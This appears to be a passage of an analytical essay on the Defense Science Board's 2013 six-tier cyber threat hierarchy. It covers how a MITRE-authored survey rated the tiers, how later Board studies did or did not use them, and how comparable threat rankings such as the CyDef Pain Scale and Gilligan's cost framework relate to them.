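Bodeau and colleagues cite the 2013 report in a short description of the "DSB Six-Tier Threat Hierarchy". They keep the report's three pairs of tiers, in which attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, discover new ones or create them. They also list other differences between the tiers, including expertise, resources, the scale of operations and the use of proxies.

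The survey also repeats the 2013 report's scheme for managing risk, which divides consequences into fixable and fatal, but Bodeau and colleagues wrote "final" instead of "fatal". If an altered chip destroys an aircraft, the loss is final, but it is fatal to the mission only if the air force has too few other aircraft.

The survey by Bodeau and colleagues describes the tiers as "frequently cited, not solely for military", in a table that doesn't list the citing works. It gives the tiers a medium mark for adoption, and it distinguishes models that people use as a point of reference from those with experienced users and published worked examples. The remark is therefore evidence that people mentioned the tiers, but not that anyone used them to plan a defence.

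Of the 18 entries the survey profiled, it found that only the tiers and a MITRE framework called DACS were meant for use beyond a single organisation. Most of the others are used to work out what could go wrong with one organisation's systems. A ranking of attackers does not depend on whose network they attack, so a group of banks could use the tiers to discuss an attacker they all face without first agreeing on a description of all their computers.

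### How well did the tiers score?

Bodeau and colleagues classed the tiers as a tool for *risk framing*, which means stating the assumptions an organisation will base its security on. For example, a bank might decide to protect itself against criminal gangs but not against a state that bribes its engineers, and its directors could use the tiers to state that decision briefly.

To stage a practice attack, the same bank would need many details that the tiers do not supply. The organisers would have to decide what the attacker wants, which employee receives the first e-mail, and what the intruder does after getting in.

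The survey gave the tiers its lowest marks for detail, complexity and rigour. It defined low rigour as "vague and incomplete; intended primarily for expository purposes". Low complexity is not necessarily a fault. ATT&CK, MITRE's own catalogue of attackers' techniques, received the same mark for complexity.

The 2013 report contains a partial answer to the charge of vagueness. The task force offered the tiers as a common language and warned the Department of Defense against using them as a pass-fail standard. People can usefully discuss "a Tier IV attacker" without agreeing on the minimum team size. But the task force also wanted the nuclear forces to withstand a "full-spectrum Tier V-VI attack", and anyone carrying out that recommendation needs to know what such an attack could include.

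Bodeau and colleagues also listed what a model should offer for each purpose. For risk framing, they set a desired level for 11 characteristics. By their own marks, the tiers reach that level on five, including the clarity of their definitions, for which risk framing requires only a low mark. They fall short on the other six:

| Characteristic | Wanted for risk framing | Mark given to the tiers |
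|---|---|---|
| Range of settings covered | Medium | Low |
| Attack scenarios covered | Medium | Low |
| Consequences covered | Medium | Low |
| Examples supplied | Medium | Low |
| Help with building scenarios | Medium | None given |
| Ease of adapting the model | High | Medium |

The low mark for settings is questionable, because the survey says elsewhere that the tiers can apply to a whole sector, an organisation, a mission or a single system, which is a wider range than most of the other models have.

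The mark for consequences is fair because the task force defined an existential cyber attack separately and did not give each tier a level of harm. The mark for examples is also fair. The task force placed two common types of attack and three real operations in its tiers, but a medium mark required at least one example for every part of a model, and the report has no example of a Tier III attack.

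A risk assessment guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, reached the desired level on more characteristics than the tiers did. So did two related MITRE methods, DACS and Cyber Prep. The survey rated them together, and they reached that level on eight characteristics. Deborah Bodeau had helped write both methods, so she was partly rating her own work.

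The survey says its comparison did not "imply criticism of any of the models surveyed", because no single model met all of the programme's needs. It also says that every model depended heavily on the quality of the analyst using it. With the tiers, for example, one analyst might place the Flame virus in Tier II because it exploited a publicly known weakness, while another might choose Tier IV because it used new cryptanalysis.

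### What did the survey take from the tiers?

Bodeau and colleagues broke the models they had surveyed into 26 concepts and listed the sources for each. They named the Defense Science Board as a source for four: the attacker, the attacker's technological sophistication, the scale of the attacker's aims and the timeframe.

The list omits how an attacker obtains vulnerabilities, the distinction the task force used to form its three pairs. It includes financial resources but doesn't cite the Board as a source for that entry, even though the 2013 pyramid gives a dollar figure for each tier. In the breakdown of the models into reusable parts, the features credited to the Board are mainly those that separate tiers *within* a pair.

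The missing distinction reappears later in the survey. Bodeau and colleagues found no existing model good enough for the Homeland Security programme, so they built one. They started from NIST's guide and added material from other frameworks. Their model includes five classes of attacker capability, which closely resemble the tiers:

| Class | What the attacker can do | Nearest tier | Main difference from that tier |
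|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | Use malicious software and strategies that other people developed | I | Very little |
| Augmented | Build new malicious software from known vulnerabilities and public tools | II | The examples include "zero day attacks" |
| Developed | Discover unknown vulnerabilities, or buy them | III and IV | Buyers count, and a team is not required |
| Advanced | Introduce vulnerabilities into commercial or open-source products | V | The attacker need not be a state |
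| Integrated | Combine cyber and other attacks to achieve a larger goal | VI | The attacker need not be a state or run many operations at once |

Some of the wording is also similar. In the 2013 report, states in Tier V "influence" commercial products and services during design, development or manufacturing. The survey's Advanced attacker does the same, and both documents put the word in quotation marks. But the survey gives no source for the five classes where it presents them. Its authors had read the 2013 report and may have borrowed from it, or may have taken the classes from another framework. The resemblance is not enough to count the five classes as an adaptation of the tiers.

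The differences show how someone might repair some of the tiers' weaknesses. By the task force's definitions, the interior ministry that buys access to the chief engineer's phone from a spyware company could belong in Tier I. The five-class scheme puts attackers who buy vulnerability information and tailored software in the Developed class, along with the people who find such flaws. A defender needs to prepare for both groups in much the same way.

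The Advanced class includes attackers who tamper with free and open-source software, so it also covers the method used against XZ Utils. It fits TeamPCP less well because it describes an attacker with "a significant degree of resources and expertise" who uses a wide range of methods, while TeamPCP used stolen passwords to plant code in popular tools. Like the task force, Bodeau and colleagues tied the ability to create a vulnerability to wealth, but they did not restrict it to governments.

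The Augmented class also does not clearly separate known from unknown vulnerabilities. Its attackers build on known vulnerabilities, yet the framework gives zero-day attacks as an example of what they produce. "Zero-day" here may mean malicious software that security products do not recognise yet. In its usual sense, the term would imply that attackers in both this class and the next one up can exploit undiscovered flaws.

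### Separating skill from everything else

The larger change in the new model is that capability is only one of several scales. Bodeau and colleagues separately describe an attacker's goals, timeframe, persistence, concern for stealth and choice of targets. The programme aimed to stage practice attacks, and the organisers have to know what the attacker is after as well as how skilled the attacker is.

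The new model separates capability from goals, which avoids the problem with Tier III, whose definition includes selling stolen data. A thief who sells a navigation contractor's designs and a hacker who breaks in out of curiosity can have the same capability but different goals.

Considering capability, timeframe and scale separately also makes Volt Typhoon easier to describe. An analyst who saw only its simpler break-ins might rate its capability as Augmented. But the group stayed inside some networks for years, which fits the model's longest timeframe, and its targets fit the widest scale, "broadly strategic", which covers aims that extend across a nation or several critical sectors.

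That scale of targets is also easier to apply than the distinction between Tiers V and VI, which depends on an unspecified number of operations. Investigators can often see whether the known victims belong to one company, one industry or several, but they can seldom count a foreign government's secret operations.

The drawback of the extra scales is that they no longer produce a single ranking. Suppose a bank faces a skilled thief who wants money this week and a less skilled spy who is prepared to stay for ten years. The thief ranks higher on the tiers. In the new model, the thief scores higher on capability and the spy scores higher on persistence, so the bank's directors must decide which matters more to them. This describes their problem more accurately but is harder to explain in a short conversation.

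### The Board's later studies

The Defense Science Board mentioned the 2013 report near the beginning of its 2016 study of cyber defence management, where a footnote identifies it as the Board's most recent study of cyber security. The footnoted sentence is about the passage of time, and the Board went on to say that many serious attacks had occurred since the 2013 report.

The Pentagon had asked the 2016 task force to find ways of assessing resilience to "different kinds and levels of cyber attack", which was close to William Lynn's request in 2011. The answer was also similar. The task force concluded that the department did not yet have the data to build a full model for identifying the systems most at risk and guiding investment.

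The task force advised the Defense Department to study attacks that had already happened. Lockheed Martin, Goldman Sachs and Australia's signals intelligence agency had each developed ways to do this, and the task force suggested that the department adopt one of their methods or develop its own. The Defense Science Board also recommended a monthly report to senior officials on where the main attacks came from, how the attackers got in and what they wanted. An analyst could use those facts to estimate an attacker's tier, but the recommendation does not require this.

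The 2017 study of deterrence cites the earlier report for its definition of "cyber", which it repeats almost word for word. When it set out the problem, the Defense Science Board grouped adversaries as major powers, regional powers or others instead of using the tiers. James Gosler co-chaired both studies, so the board knew about the tiers when it chose the new grouping.

The grouping also puts less weight than the tiers do on whether attackers build or buy their tools. The tiers rank what attackers can do without outside help, but the 2017 task force warned that Iran and North Korea might cause a catastrophe with "indigenous or purchased" cyber tools. For a government deciding whom to deter, it matters little whether Iran's own engineers found the flaw a tool exploits.

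The public part of the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017) does not cite the 2013 report or use the tiers, although the two studies overlap in subject and people. Paul Kaminski, who had endorsed the 2013 report as the Board's chairman, and Fred Schneider, who had served on the 2013 task force, were both members of the new one, and Gosler briefed it. Both task forces also drew the same distinction, between inherent and operationally introduced vulnerabilities in 2013 and between "latent vulnerabilities" and "malicious insertion" in 2017.

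The people involved certainly knew of the earlier report, but that does not show where the distinction came from, because the Board had been using a version of it since at least 2007.

According to the supply chain study, an attacker who finds a latent flaw does not need to plant one. This is also an argument against ranking the creation of flaws above their discovery. Latent flaws can be extremely widespread. The Defense Science Board cited Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips produced from 2010 onwards. Researchers showed in 2015 how to exploit it to gain greater control of a computer, and by the Board's account essentially every computer made in the intervening years was vulnerable.

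The 2013 report ranks attackers by the most they can do, so it reasonably places a state that can plant flaws above a team that can only look for existing ones, since the state can do both. But the ranking does not help an official who wants to know which attack would do more damage. A Tier IV team that discovered Rowhammer first could have threatened far more computers than a Tier V state with one altered chip.

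The same study gives an example that fits badly with a top level made up only of states. FTDI, a chip company, used a Windows driver update to disable computers that contained unauthorised copies of its chips. The Defense Science Board saw this as a demonstration of the whole cycle, from inserting a component to activating it and achieving an effect. FTDI was defending its business, and it could reach its targets because Windows delivered the update.

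Gosler also co-chaired the task force for the Defense Science Board's *Cyber as a Strategic Capability* (2018). Its public summary mentions the 2017 deterrence study but not the 2013 report, and does not use the tiers. The task force instead studied how the United States could use its own cyber capabilities to achieve its strategic aims.

Some of the 2013 advice is still recognisable in the public summary. The Defense Science Board found that effective offensive operations depend on the resilience of important military and civilian systems. It also proposed a permanent red team programme under the National Security Agency, and referred readers to the deterrence study for that proposal. The full version is classified, so it is unclear from the summary whether the task force used the tiers there.

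### Similar rankings that do not cite the report

*The Cyber Defense (CyDef) Model for Assessing Countermeasure Capabilities* (Kimura, DeVries and Gordon, 2017) does not cite the 2013 report, though its model looks like a descendant of the tiers. The paper came from Sandia National Laboratories, where Gosler spent much of his career, and its "Pain Scale" is based on a pyramid with six levels of difficulty. It credits the pyramid to the security specialist David Bianco. Its only other references are to Lockheed Martin's model of the stages of an attack and a humorous pain scale from a web comic.

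The scale also ranks defences by how much trouble they cause an attacker. The lowest-ranked defences recognise a malicious file by its digital fingerprint, which the attacker can change by altering the file slightly. The highest-ranked defences force attackers to change their whole way of working.

A defence that scores high on this scale may not stop a high-tier attacker. A network monitor might force every ordinary intruder to adopt new methods and still do nothing about an altered chip that activates when an aircraft reaches a certain speed. The tiers and the Pain Scale could therefore be used together, but not as substitutes for each other.

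Kimura and colleagues nonetheless recommend, as the 2013 task force did, stopping as many attacks as possible automatically so that staff have time for the most sophisticated intruders. The task force called this reducing the "noise level". The two groups could easily have reached this conclusion separately, since anyone who runs a busy network has the same shortage of staff.

A closer match appeared nine months after the 2013 report. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Gilligan, 2013) proposed a way for organisations to decide how much to spend on security. Gilligan wrote it with a committee of AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and related fields. Its scale of threats runs from attackers who exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities, perhaps with tools from the web, to organised criminals or states that exploit "maliciously inserted or previously undiscovered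 vulnerabilities".

Gilligan's paper includes all three of the task force's kinds of vulnerability, but its reference list does not include the Board's report. Gilligan grouped discovered and inserted flaws together at the top, whereas the task force drew its most important line between them. He recognized that criminals as well as states could use inserted flaws, which fits TeamPCP better than limiting Tier V to states.

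Gilligan's framework has a second scale, for how much an organisation depends on the system under attack. He recommended basic protection for everything and stronger protection for the most important functions, kept in separate "enclaves". Where a sophisticated attack would do little harm, he advised accepting the risk. The task force reached much the same result by segmenting a small part of the armed forces. Gilligan's second scale makes the reasoning easier to follow, because it shows officials why they should spend different amounts on protecting the payroll system and the bombers, even if both may face the same attacker.

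Gilligan also offered evidence that automation could pay for better security, which the task force had claimed without showing its calculations. In 2005 and 2006, the Air Force installed a standard set of Microsoft software on more than 500,000 computers and automated its updates. According to the paper, the savings easily exceeded the cost, mainly because the Air Force needed several thousand fewer system administrators. Gilligan had been the Air Force's chief information officer, so he was not a neutral judge, and the paper does not include the project's accounts. The example concerns protection against known vulnerabilities, so it does not show that automation would make it cheaper to find an altered chip.
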